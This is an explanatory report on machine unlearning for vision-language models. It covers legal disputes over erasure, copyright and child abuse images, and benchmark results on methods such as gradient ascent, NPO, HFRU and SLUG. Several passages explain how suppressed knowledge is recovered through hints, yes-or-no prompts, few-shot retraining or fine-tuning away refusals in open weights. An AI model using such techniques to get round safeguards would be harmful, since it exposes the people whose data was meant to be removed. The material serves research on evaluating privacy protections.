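
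The third test shows that Qwen3-VL-8B had not forgotten the celebrities. It chose the right name only 0.7% of the time because it followed the instruction to avoid the name it had just received. A model that had forgotten them would guess, and would be right about a quarter of the time. Evaluators who expected forgetting to produce the lowest possible score would mistake this result for forgetting.

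An instruction could not have made these models forget, because it leaves their parameters unchanged. Tan and colleagues show that such instructions are also unreliable at suppressing the answer. Their test was harsh in that the models had to pick one of four options and could not decline to answer. It also did not cover refusals trained into a model by its company, or separate filters. All 13 models were small and open, and the leading commercial ones might follow the instruction much better.

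### When the parameters are public

Most of these protections depend on a company controlling how people use the model. Once anyone can download the parameters, users can run the model on their own computers without the company's filters, account checks or limits on repeated questions. Bogen and colleagues point out that an open model cannot enforce such safeguards by itself, so whoever builds a product with it has to add them again. Refusals trained into the model remain in the downloaded parameters, but a user can remove them with further training, or read the model's internal vectors without generating an answer.

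Contrastive models such as CLIP don't generate text, so they can't refuse a request. Webster and Furon's attack on CLIP needed only similarity scores, which anyone who has the model can compute. A company that offered CLIP as an online service could block searches for names, but OpenAI's original models and the OpenCLIP models are already public.

Publication limits unlearning in the same way. If a developer removes a record from an open model and releases a new version, the copies that people already have don't change. The removal is useful mainly between training and the first release, or for copies downloaded later.

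### Removing data and preventing an output

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues raise the more basic objection that "unlearning" covers two goals: removing the influence of training data from a model's parameters, and preventing the model from producing certain outputs. They argue that achieving one does not achieve the other.

Blocking an output leaves the information in the parameters, where it can still affect other answers or come out in response to an unusual prompt. Removing data from the training set does not stop a model from inferring the same facts. A model retrained without one woman's medical records may still work out her illness from her age, address and symptoms, because it has learned from the records of similar patients. A user can also include the deleted information in a prompt, and the model can then use it as if it had never been removed.

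The gap is wider when the target is a concept. To stop an image generator from drawing Spiderman, a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of the character, but photographs of people in Spiderman costumes would remain. Deleting everything related to comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might work, but it would make the model much worse. Because there is no obvious place to stop, even the retrained model that is supposed to serve as the standard depends on somebody's choice of what to delete. Bogen and colleagues conclude that the real goal is often to prevent outputs, and that unlearning alone will not make a model comply with whatever a law or policy requires.

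*Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) supports part of this argument. It reports that existing unlearning methods are inconsistent with the original definition of unlearning, and examines the problem using datasets that contain similar examples.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, accepts the distinction but settles for suppressing outputs. It argues that this is more practical because complete removal is difficult to guarantee and may damage the model. Suppression is sensible for a model on a company's own servers, but it is the same kind of protection as refusals and filters, which become much weaker when the parameters are public.

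Another reply is that removal can be worthwhile even if it changes no output. If a man objects that a company used his photographs without permission, his objection is separate from what the model can infer about him from other people's data. Bogen and colleagues agree that removal may be enough in such a case, and the definition that Yoon and colleagues defend also supports this view.

The objection is also weaker for details that nobody can guess. A model can draw Mickey Mouse without having trained on the copyrighted pictures because the character appears in so many others. Bogen and colleagues extend the point to telephone numbers, since a model may produce a deleted number from its general knowledge of what numbers look like, but this is very unlikely for any given number. If a passport number has nine random digits and occurs nowhere else, a model that never trained on it has a one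 in a billion chance of producing it per attempt, and the user couldn't tell which number was right. Removing every copy of such a detail does almost as much as preventing the output, but removal may do very little for an illness, a home city or a cartoon character.

### When removal has no good substitute

The need for unlearning is clearest when an open model is nearly ready for release. Suppose a developer discovers after months of training that the model can reproduce details from medical forms. It is too late to filter the training data, retraining would take months more, and users could train the model to stop refusing. Unless the developer cancels the release or keeps the model on its own servers, the only remaining option is to change the parameters before anyone downloads them.

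Some contrastive models link faces to names, or groups of people to insults. The harm comes from their similarity scores, which other software may use to search or sort pictures without anyone reading an answer. A filter could block some searches, but it couldn't correct scores that rank a respectful caption below an insulting one. Retraining would require finding the thousands of image-text pairs the model learned the association from.

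The third case is a complaint about the use of the data itself. A person who withdraws consent may object to a company still profiting from their pictures, whether or not the model can name them. Images of child sexual abuse raise the same issue more seriously, because blocking the model's outputs doesn't remove what it learned from the images. Bogen and colleagues say that removal may be necessary for such images, though not sufficient. Retraining without the images is the only certain way to remove their influence. A developer who can't afford to retrain can either withdraw the model or use an approximate method whose success is hard to verify.

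## Does the law require removal from a trained model?

Authorities can sometimes make a company delete a whole model, but the law has not settled whether a company must remove one person's data, or one work, from a model it keeps. The answer depends largely on whether the model's parameters contain personal data or a copy of the work. European data protection authorities have disagreed about personal data, and courts in London and Munich reached different conclusions about copies within a week of each other in November 2025. None of these authorities has said that approximate unlearning would be enough.

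### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a captioned family photograph. The right applies, for example, when a company no longer needs the data, when the person withdraws the consent the company relied on, or when the company had no legal basis for using the data. There are exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. Velli (2024) notes that an authority can also order erasure on its own initiative if a company has processed data unlawfully, though erasure may be technically complex for a model trained on the data.

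If a developer has a woman's photograph and its caption in a training collection and she makes a valid request, the developer has to delete that copy. Whether the developer must also change the model depends on whether the model still contains information about her, and Article 17 doesn't mention trained models.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, issued Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, but the opinion rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is automatically anonymous. An authority has to examine each model, and the model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, both by direct extraction and through ordinary queries. The authority has to consider any means that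 the developer or somebody else is reasonably likely to use.

According to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, authorities should assess this in light of older EU guidance on anonymisation, which is about whether anyone can single out a person, link records about them or infer facts about them. PSC Europe's *Processing personal data in AI models* adds that the assessment covers both deliberate attacks, such as membership inference, and accidental leaks in answers to ordinary questions.

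The test sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", and a low extraction rate can still affect many people in a web-sized collection. If an attack recovered details from one résumé in 10,000, it would expose about 17 of the estimated 168,000 résumé images in CommonPool. CLIP models trained on LAION would have trouble passing the test, since researchers have used them to name many public figures from photographs. A generative VLM is more likely to pass, because membership inference on matched images is close to chance, but its developer would still have to consider unusual records. Refusals and output filters would carry little weight once the parameters are public.

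If a developer has broken the law during training, the authority can choose between several remedies. The lawyer Odia Kagan lists them:

- a fine
- a temporary limit on the processing
- erasure of the part of the dataset that the developer processed unlawfully
- deletion of particular people's data
- erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both, depending on the facts and on whether this is proportionate

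Under the principle of proportionality, a large model probably would not have to be deleted over a single photograph. A face-recognition model built mostly from unlawfully collected portraits would be at much greater risk of deletion.

The Opinion also gives developers a reason to attempt unlearning. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains that if a developer anonymises a model after unlawful training, the earlier breach should not make later use of the model unlawful, provided that this use involves no personal data. But the anonymity test applies to the whole model, so removing one woman's photograph does not make a model anonymous if it can still name thousands of other people. A developer could in principle satisfy her own request without anonymising everything else, but the Board has not said what evidence would be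 enough to show that her data is gone.

### The Hamburg authority's view

Five months before the Opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority took nearly the opposite position in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). The first of the paper's three theses, quoted in poklaszlo's blog post *Do large language models store personal data?* (2024), is that merely storing a language model is not processing under the GDPR because the model stores no personal data. The authority accepted that a chatbot might output such data, but argued that the model itself stores none because it lacks a "direct, targeted association to individuals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024).

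It follows that nobody can demand erasure from the model itself. Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation* reports that people can still ask for information, correction or deletion for an AI system's inputs and outputs. On this view, a company could answer the woman's request by stopping its chatbot from giving out her details, without changing the model's parameters.

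The argument was made about language models and fits VLMs less well. Contrastive training on a portrait captioned with a name is designed to create such a direct association between the face and the name, and the attacks on CLIP show that it often does.

Other German authorities have been less willing to exempt the model. Baden-Württemberg's said in October 2024 that a person may be identifiable from numbers that encode data, and that providers must assess whether outsiders could obtain personal data from a system's output, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The federal commissioner, the BfDI, has said that models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim, and it ran a consultation on the subject until 31 August 2025 (*Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal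 data in AI models*, BfDI, 2025). The Hamburg paper is therefore a weak basis for refusing an erasure request. It also predates the Board's Opinion and concerns only language models, and neither document binds a court.

### Song lyrics in Munich

In copyright law, the corresponding question is whether the parameters contain a copy of a work. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. Meese (2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*) reports that the court found two acts of reproduction, one when the model memorised the lyrics and another when it gave them to a user.

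OpenAI relied on the exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works for automated analysis under certain conditions. The court accepted that this exception covers assembling a training dataset, but not training the model itself. According to CMS, the court also considered it irrelevant that the lyrics exist only as probability values spread over many parameters, because the model could reproduce them.

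This is the first of these cases in which material in the parameters is unlawful in itself, whether or not anyone prompts the model for it. According to Hogan Lovells, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* reports that the court also ordered disclosure and left the amount of damages for later.

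How OpenAI should comply is less clear. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* says the court acknowledged that training data is hard to remove from a model but still made providers responsible for preventing further infringements. The law firm suggests output filters, internal guidelines, licences, and retraining for future versions. A filter addresses only the second act of reproduction, which occurs in the outputs. If the lyrics stored in a model on a German server are unlawful copies, they remain unlawful even if the filter works perfectly. A licence or a model retrained without the lyrics would solve both problems.

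Approximate unlearning might also work, since the court's finding depends on the model being able to reproduce the lyrics. If nobody could extract them, the model would arguably no longer contain a copy. The court has not ruled on such a model, and it would have to decide how hard a claimant may try to extract the lyrics.

In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik objects that the court mistook incidental memorisation for copying, stretched the meaning of "reproduction" and undermined the purpose of the text-mining exception. The last point is serious, because the exception is of little use to developers if they can lawfully assemble a dataset but not train on it. The objection to calling memorised text a copy is weaker when a model can write out a whole song, because the rights holder loses as much as if the lyrics were stored in an ordinary file.

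The judgment was not final when it appeared. OpenAI said it would appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court, and the case could also be referred to the EU's Court of Justice.

### Photographs in London

A week earlier, on 4 November 2025, the English High Court decided Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains that Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its copyright claim about the outputs. The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which can include importing an "infringing copy" made elsewhere. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, summarises Getty's argument that importing the model's parameters was unlawful because making them would have infringed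 copyright if Stability had done so in the United Kingdom.

The claim failed because the judge held that an article must contain a copy of a work to be an infringing copy, and that Stable Diffusion's parameters contained none of Getty's photographs. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim, over generated pictures that showed its watermark. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* notes that the judge held Stability responsible for these pictures, rather than the user who wrote the prompt, because Stability controlled the training data. Blocking watermarks in the output would presumably prevent that kind of infringement.

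The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, partly because the courts applied different statutes. The Munich court also had evidence that the model reproduced lyrics, while the London court treated Stable Diffusion as storing no works. Image generators occasionally produce near-copies of training pictures, and a claimant who could demonstrate one would have a stronger case in London than Getty had.

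Getty has permission to appeal in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, where the High Court judge called the issue one on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". Getty argues that something can be an infringing copy even if nobody ever made an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). Hogan Lovells' case tracker lists the appeal as pending. If Getty wins, a model's legal status could depend on how the developer made it rather than what it contains, and unlearning would be little help because it changes only the contents.

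Neither ruling concerned a VLM. A generative VLM that had memorised a long caption or a page of a book would resemble the model in the Munich case. Photographs are different, because neither generative VLMs nor contrastive models output pictures. A photographer would probably do better to complain about the copies the developer made to train the model.

### Orders to delete models in the United States

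The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 17, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models as a penalty for deceiving people about their data.

The first such order about photographs concerned Everalbum, whose app Ever stored users' pictures. The FTC (2021) alleged that the company automatically turned on face recognition for everyone except users in three US states and the European Union, and gave those affected no way to turn it off. It also alleged that Everalbum kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, despite having told them it would delete the pictures. According to the JOLT Digest, Everalbum used photographs from the app to develop face-recognition technology that it sold to other businesses.

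Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete those users' photos and all face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with Ever users' photos. The final order of May 2021 covered models developed "in whole or in part" from photos the company had used without permission, according to DisputeSoft's *FTC Orders Everalbum to Destroy Illegally Obtained Facial Recognition Algorithms*. FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the deletion requirement an "important course correction" from earlier settlements. The FTC has since obtained similar terms from WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) in 2022 over children's data, and from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over face recognition in its shops.

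This remedy is stricter than either European approach. Everalbum's use of the photographs in training was enough, and the FTC did not have to show that the models had memorised any of them, or that anyone could extract one. Even after unlearning, a model would presumably still count as developed partly from those photographs, so only deleting it and training a new one on lawful data would clearly comply.

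However, Everalbum is a limited precedent for web-trained VLMs. It was a settlement, not a court's ruling on a disputed point of law, and it concerned a company that had broken promises to its own customers. A developer that trained on a public web crawl usually made no promises to the people in the pictures. The words "in part" would also mean that one unlawfully obtained picture among billions of training examples was enough to require deleting the model.

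### The class action against xAI

On 26 August 2026, an anonymous woman, Jane Doe 1, sued Elon Musk's company xAI in a federal court in California. She alleges that xAI trained its chatbot Grok, which can also generate and edit pictures, on images of her sexual abuse as a small child. These images have circulated online for about two decades. According to Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026), this appears to be the first publicly reported suit to make this allegation against xAI. Earlier suits mainly alleged that Grok turned ordinary photographs of children into abuse images.

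The complaint alleges that Grok generated new abuse images of the plaintiff and other victims. It also alleges that xAI's terms treat public posts on the social network X, and Grok's own outputs, as training data by default, so abuse images posted there could have entered training and led Grok to generate more. The complaint argues that deleting individual files does not solve this, because removing an example's influence from a trained model is technically difficult.

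The evidence reported so far supports the first claim better than the second. The Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* reports that, according to the plaintiff's lawyers, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection used the digital fingerprints of the known images to identify AI-generated images of her on X. But a user could have uploaded an old image and asked Grok to alter it, and the result might match in the same way even if Grok had never trained on her images. Terms that allow a company to train on all public posts don't prove that it trained on a particular one. xAI's internal records could show whether Grok trained on her images, and the plaintiff may be able to obtain them if the case proceeds.

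AFP's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) reports that the plaintiff is seeking damages from xAI under Masha's Law, a US statute that lets victims of child sexual exploitation recover at least $150,000 per violation. The proposed class has thousands of members, and a thousand people with one violation each would be entitled to at least $150 million. The suit also asks the court to stop xAI from generating, possessing or transporting abuse material and to order it to destroy what it holds. Press accounts describe this as a demand to destroy illegal material, not Grok itself. If the plaintiff proves that Grok was trained on the images, the court may have to decide whether the model's parameters count as illegal material.

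xAI has not publicly answered the training allegation. Neither it nor its parent company SpaceX responded to reporters' questions about the suit. In January, before the suit, Musk had written that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors from Grok, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*.

The company responded in November, when Oregon and Virginia sued over Grok's outputs and its operators' assurances about safety. In a statement quoted by Silverman (2026) in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, it blamed users who had deliberately circumvented its safeguards. It added that Grok's protections are designed to refuse such requests and that classifiers check every prompt and generated picture. These measures are relevant to Oregon's complaint, which accuses the companies of inadequate filtering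 and misleading consumers, but they don't address whether abuse images were in the training data or what the model retained from them.

A separate class action makes a similar allegation about an open model. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the plaintiffs, says the amended complaint accuses Stability AI of training its models on abuse images and releasing the models without adequate safeguards, which allowed others to build "nudify" apps with them. A court order to stop distributing such a model would not affect the copies people already have.

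### Whether approximate unlearning would comply

| Rule or case | Must the company change or delete the model? | Are blocked outputs enough? | Would approximate unlearning do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and Opinion 28/2024 | Possibly, if the model contains personal data | Not if people can extract the data another way | Open |
| Hamburg paper | No | Apparently yes | Unnecessary |
| GEMA v OpenAI | Yes, on the court's reasoning, unless OpenAI obtains a licence or stores the model outside Germany | No, for a model stored in Germany | Open |
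| Getty v Stability AI | No, unless the appeal changes this | Probably, for the trade mark infringement | Unnecessary for now |
| Everalbum order | Yes, by deleting it | No | Probably not |
| Class action against xAI | Undecided | The plaintiff argues not | Undecided |

The open entries are those where the outcome depends on what someone can recover from the model. In those cases, a developer could argue that approximate unlearning has removed the data or the copy, and the dispute would be about the evidence for that claim. An authority would need to know which attacks the developer had tried, and whether they included further training and direct inspection of the parameters as well as prompts. Such evidence would not help the developer where liability depends on how the model was made, as in the Everalbum order and Getty's appeal.

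Unlearning may also not be enough to comply with an erasure request, because the model can still infer personal data about someone from a new photograph. Under the GDPR, that person could object to this output too, and the practical remedy would be to block it.

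## How does unlearning work in a vision-language model, and can the information be recovered?

Most unlearning methods briefly train a finished VLM further so that it stops giving certain answers. Others leave its parameters unchanged and alter its internal vectors while it is in use. In tests on celebrities' faces, several methods stopped a model from naming the selected celebrities, but a hint, a yes-or-no question or further training on about a dozen pictures often restored the recognition. A few methods resisted these attempts better, but none of the tests compared the unlearned model with one that had never been trained on those people.

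### What the methods change

Lin and colleagues sort the methods for VLMs by the part of the model they alter:

| What changes | How | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | Further training of the whole model | Gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation |
| Vision encoder | Further training of the part that turns pictures into vectors | HFRU |
| Selected parameters | Changes only to the layers or single parameters most involved | SLUG, MMUnlearner |
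| Activations | Changes to the vectors inside a running model, with the parameters left as they were | CAGUL |

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) instead sorts twelve methods for text models by their aim. Some change the probabilities of answers, some disrupt the model's internal representations, and some teach the model to refuse. The two classifications are independent, so a method can teach refusals by changing all the parameters or only a few.

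### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. Let x be a picture with a question and a the answer to be forgotten. The loss on this example is

$$L_f(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(a \mid x)$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters. Ordinary training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient ascent moves them the opposite way, with a step size η:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla_\theta L_f(\theta)$$

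Each step makes the answer less likely, but the procedure has no natural end because the loss has no upper limit. Halving the probability always adds 0.69 to the loss, whether the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25 or from one in a million to one in two million. The push also grows as the answer becomes less likely. For a one-word answer with probability p, the push on the word's score is proportional to 1 − p, which rises from 0.1 when p is 0.9 to 0.99 when p is 0.01. In ordinary training, the push fades as the model gets the answer right.

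The parameters that produce one person's name also help to produce other names and ordinary sentences, so removing that name damages those outputs too. *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a model to which researchers had applied an existing unlearning method. The model repeated a single word over and over when asked which city somebody lived in, and gave the same word when asked for the hair colour of the person in a picture. It would have scored excellently on a test that counted only leaked facts.

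Developers therefore usually add terms to the loss that protect other abilities. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, used a common version with three terms:

$$L = -0.5\,\mathrm{CE}(x_h, y_h) + \mathrm{CE}(x_h, y_r) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, p_\theta;\, x_n)$$

CE is the usual training loss. The first term performs gradient ascent on the loss for a harmful answer $y_h$ to a harmful request $x_h$. The second trains the model to give a refusal $y_r$ to the same request. The last penalises any difference between the model's predictions on harmless inputs $x_n$ and those of a frozen copy of the original model.

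### Negative preference optimisation

Ruiqi Zhang and co-authors proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) in 2024 to make gradient ascent slow down by itself. It also uses a frozen copy of the original model. Its loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(a \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

averaged over the forget set. The fraction compares the answer's current probability with its probability in the original model. Call it r. It starts at 1 and falls as unlearning proceeds. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this one has a floor, since it approaches zero as r does.

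Differentiating the formula shows that each NPO step is a gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. With β at 0.5, the multiplier is 1 at the start, 0.18 once the answer is 100 times less likely, and 0.02 once it is 10,000 times less likely. If β is close to zero, the multiplier stays near 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

The slowdown limits the updates from the forget set, but the formula has no term for the retain set. A model can still lose other knowledge during unlearning, particularly if the faces or facts to keep resemble those to forget.

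### Methods that change less

HFRU changes only the vision encoder, on the theory that a model can't be prompted to name George Osborne in a photograph if it no longer recognises him. It first trains the encoder on pictures of the person with wrong labels, which breaks the link between the face and the name. This alone would leave a model that confidently gives wrong names. A further stage of reinforcement learning therefore rewards the model for leaving out the forgotten name, recognising everybody else, and giving sensible general descriptions such as "a man in a suit".

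SLUG changes a single layer in a single direction. It estimates how much each layer matters for the person to be forgotten and how much for everything else. It then picks a layer that matters a lot for that person and relatively little for the rest, computes one gradient for that layer, and tries different step sizes until the forgetting is strong enough. This takes very little computation, but the result depends on one layer holding most of the relevant knowledge.

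MMUnlearner selects individual parameters instead. It estimates how strongly each one affects the model's knowledge of the faces to forget, the faces to keep, and text. A parameter with an importance of 0.8 for the faces to forget and 0.1 for the other two would be a good candidate for change, while one with 0.8 for the faces to forget and 0.7 for the other two would stay unchanged. It then runs a form of gradient ascent on the chosen parameters.

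CAGUL freezes the model's parameters and adds small modules around it (Bhaila, Komanduri and colleagues, 2025, *Cross-Modal Attention Guided Unlearning in Vision-Language Models*). A classifier uses the vectors of an incoming picture to predict whether it shows someone in the forget set. If so, the system finds the image patches that receive the least attention from the question, and a small network rewrites their vectors. The researchers trained this network so that the language model would decline private questions about the person's health or criminal record and still answer harmless ones. The system leaves the patches with the most attention unchanged, so the model can still describe the picture.

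CAGUL by design suppresses information without removing it, so anyone who runs the model without the extra modules gets the original model back. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026), a survey, lists reversibility as an advantage of such controls. Reversibility is useful to a company that wants to adjust its own service, but it is a drawback for an open model. The classifier also needs an image, so it presumably does nothing when a user types the person's name and asks about their health.

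### Safe-CLIP and unsafe concepts

Contrastive models need a different approach because they don't generate answers that a developer could make less likely. Safe-CLIP, which Samuele Poppi and co-authors published in 2024, changes the vectors that CLIP assigns to unsafe pictures and captions. To create the training data, the researchers trained a language model to rewrite harmless captions as sexual or violent ones, then used an image generator to make pictures for them. Each training example paired a safe caption and picture with an unsafe caption and picture on a similar subject.

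They then trained CLIP to give the unsafe caption and picture nearly the same vectors as their safe counterparts, while keeping the safe vectors where they were in the original model. After this training, a search with an unsafe query should return mostly harmless pictures, and an image generator that uses the altered text encoder should also draw something harmless.

This approach suits a concept spread over millions of web pages because nobody has to find those pages, but it doesn't show that the model has forgotten any particular training image. The altered model should also be worse at detecting unsafe pictures, which is one of CLIP's uses.

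### Ten celebrities, three to forget

The most direct comparison of unlearning methods for generative VLMs is by Lin and colleagues, who tested them in May 2026 on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model from Alibaba. They used 500 photographs of each of ten celebrities from VGGFace2 and kept a fifth for testing. They wanted the model to forget the football manager Alex Ferguson and the politicians Chris Christie and George Osborne, but still recognise the other seven, including Arsène Wenger and Benedict Cumberbatch. They chose only people whom the model already named correctly in more than 400 photographs, so the test concerns well-known faces learned from many pictures.

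The forgetting score is the share of test pictures of the three people in which the model fails to name the person. The retention score is the share of pictures of the other seven in which it names the person correctly. Before any unlearning, the forgetting score was already 22.67% (68 of 300 pictures), so later scores have to be compared with this figure rather than with zero.

The table gives forgetting and then retention, in per cent. The hint is a sentence about the person's career, placed before the question.

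| Method | "What's the name?" | Yes-or-no question | With a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.67 / 81.14 | 2.00 / 99.14 | 10.33 / 95.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 100.00 / 0.00 | 100.00 / 0.14 | 100.00 / 0.43 |
| NPO | 99.67 / 4.71 | 99.67 / 0.14 | 100.00 / 0.00 |
| WGA | 39.67 / 93.43 | 76.67 / 97.71 | 36.00 / 98.29 |
| RAZOR | 94.00 / 40.29 | 7.00 / 95.00 | 85.00 / 65.57 |
| HFRU | 99.67 / 99.14 | 96.00 / 99.43 | 99.67 / 99.86 |
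| MMUnlearner | 100.00 / 86.86 | 59.00 / 99.29 | 100.00 / 96.71 |
| SLUG | 95.67 / 21.29 | 11.33 / 95.00 | 67.33 / 57.86 |

WGA is a version of gradient ascent that concentrates on words to which the model still assigns a high probability. RAZOR edits selected layers of the vision encoder.

Gradient ascent made the model forget all three people, and the other seven too. The model's average score on four general tests of vision and language fell from 59.92 to 46.60. Lin and colleagues also average the forgetting and retention scores over three kinds of question. On that measure, the model scored 50.02 after gradient ascent and 50.52 before it. This average can't distinguish a model that has forgotten everything from one that has forgotten nothing, so forgetting and retention need to be reported separately.

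The damage gradient ascent does to a model depends on how long and how strongly a developer applies it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, applied it to Qwen3-VL-8B after teaching the model facts about 60 invented people. The model still answered 91.90% of direct questions about the five people it was supposed to forget, down from 98.57%, and 99.39% of those about the rest. The method did almost no damage in this test because it had almost no effect on the model. Both studies tested only one setting for each method, so they provide little evidence of the best result each method could achieve.

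HFRU performed far better than the other methods. After it was applied, the model named the forgotten people in one picture out of 300 and the seven others in 694 of 700. But the original model named those seven in only 568 pictures, so HFRU trained it to recognise them better rather than just preserving what it knew. The retention score doesn't measure how HFRU affects the thousands of faces in neither set. The comparison also calls for caution because the five researchers who made it developed HFRU and took the testing procedure from their HFRU paper. They acknowledge that they simplified some details of the other methods for consistency.

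### Yes-or-no questions

The ranking changed when the question named the person, as in "Is the person in the image George Osborne?" After unlearning with RAZOR, the model had seemed to forget the three people in 94% of pictures, but it failed to confirm the name in only 7% when the question supplied it. SLUG's score fell from 95.67% to 11.33% and MMUnlearner's from 100% to 59%, while WGA's rose. HFRU still scored 96%, which fits the idea that its changes to the vision encoder alter the visual information the model uses, while the other methods mostly make a name harder to produce.

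However, the test has a serious gap because every question contained the true name of the person pictured, and Lin and colleagues describe no questions with false names. A "yes" counted as a success for the seven retained people, and any other answer counted as forgetting for the other three. A model that said "yes" to everything would score 0% for forgetting and 100% for retention, which is close to SLUG's 11.33% and 95%. The original model's scores of 2% and 99.14% are even closer.

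These scores therefore can't show whether the model still recognised Osborne after SLUG or tended to answer "yes" whoever was pictured. Asking "Is this George Osborne?" about photographs of other men would distinguish the two. If the model answered "yes" for 89% of his pictures and 5% of theirs, it would clearly still recognise him, but if it answered "yes" for 85% of theirs, its answers would be little evidence that it did. HFRU's result is more reliable because the model answered "no" for the three and "yes" for the seven, and always giving the same answer can't produce both. Asking about Ferguson's photographs using false names would still be useful, to show whether the model now identifies him as somebody else.

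Sun and colleagues have a similar problem in one of their tests, where a model sees two items that belong to the same invented person, such as two photographs, and has to confirm the match. All the pairs match, so "yes" is always right. After one version of MMUnlearner, Qwen3-VL-2B confirmed 92.5% of the pairs for forgotten people, up from 42.5%. The rate for retained people also rose, from 34.09% to 73.64%, which suggests that the model had become more likely to say "yes" to any pair. Sun and colleagues instead take such increases for forgotten people as a sign that reducing one privacy risk can raise another.

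### Contextual hints

The hints described each person loosely, for example as a former politician associated with economic policy. With them, the share of pictures in which the model named the forgotten person rose from 4.33% to 32.67% for SLUG and from 6% to 15% for RAZOR. The shares for HFRU and MMUnlearner didn't change. Lin and colleagues explain the effect as a combination of weak signals, in which the hint primes the language model for a certain kind of person and the remaining visual signal is then enough to pick out the name.

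Some of the increase comes from the hint itself. With the hint, the original model also named the three people more often, in 89.67% of pictures rather than 77.33%, a gain of about 12 percentage points. SLUG's gain of 28 points is well above that, but RAZOR's gain of 9 is smaller. A football hint could also lead a model to guess Alex Ferguson from a photograph it hardly recognises, because few managers are as famous.

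*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises this worry about tests of text models and proposes a principle of minimal information injection, which limits how much information a test may give the model. For faces, a simple control would be to give the same hint with a stranger's photograph and count how often the model still says "Ferguson".

### Retraining on a few pictures

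Lin and colleagues then trained the unlearned models again on a random share of the forget set, using the answers that the original model had given for those pictures. If the share refers to the 400 training pictures per person, 1% is only 12 pictures. The table shows the forgetting score on the simple name question:

| Method | Before | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUG | 95.67 | 13.00 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
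| RAZOR | 94.00 | 21.67 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| HFRU | 99.67 | 84.33 | 92.00 | 3.33 | 1.33 |
| MMUnlearner | 100.00 | 99.67 | 100.00 | 54.67 | 15.67 |
| Gradient ascent | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 68.33 | 68.33 |

One per cent of the data completely undid SLUG's effect, leaving its score at 13%, below the original model's 22.67%. HFRU held up much better on this question, but its score on the yes-or-no question fell from 96% to 38.67%. MMUnlearner was the most durable method that left the model usable. Gradient ascent appeared more durable, but at 1% and 10% its model could name almost nobody, so its high score is not evidence that the three names were gone.

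The right-hand columns are harder to interpret because the model may be learning the faces anew instead of recovering them. A quarter of the forget set is about 100 pictures of each person, enough to teach many models a new face. Distinguishing recovery from new learning would require a comparison model with no earlier exposure to the three people, trained on the same pictures, but no such model exists for celebrities this famous.

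The retention scores are better evidence that the knowledge survived. SLUG reduced the rate of correct names for the seven retained people from 81.14% to 21.29%. After retraining on 1% of the forget set, which shows only the other three people, the score returned to 82%. RAZOR's score also rose, from 40.29% to 82.71%. A dozen pictures of Ferguson, Christie and Osborne can't teach a model what Viktor Orbán, one of the seven, looks like, so that knowledge must have still been in the parameters, and the unlearning had only blocked access to it. Much the same probably happened to the three names the model was meant to forget.

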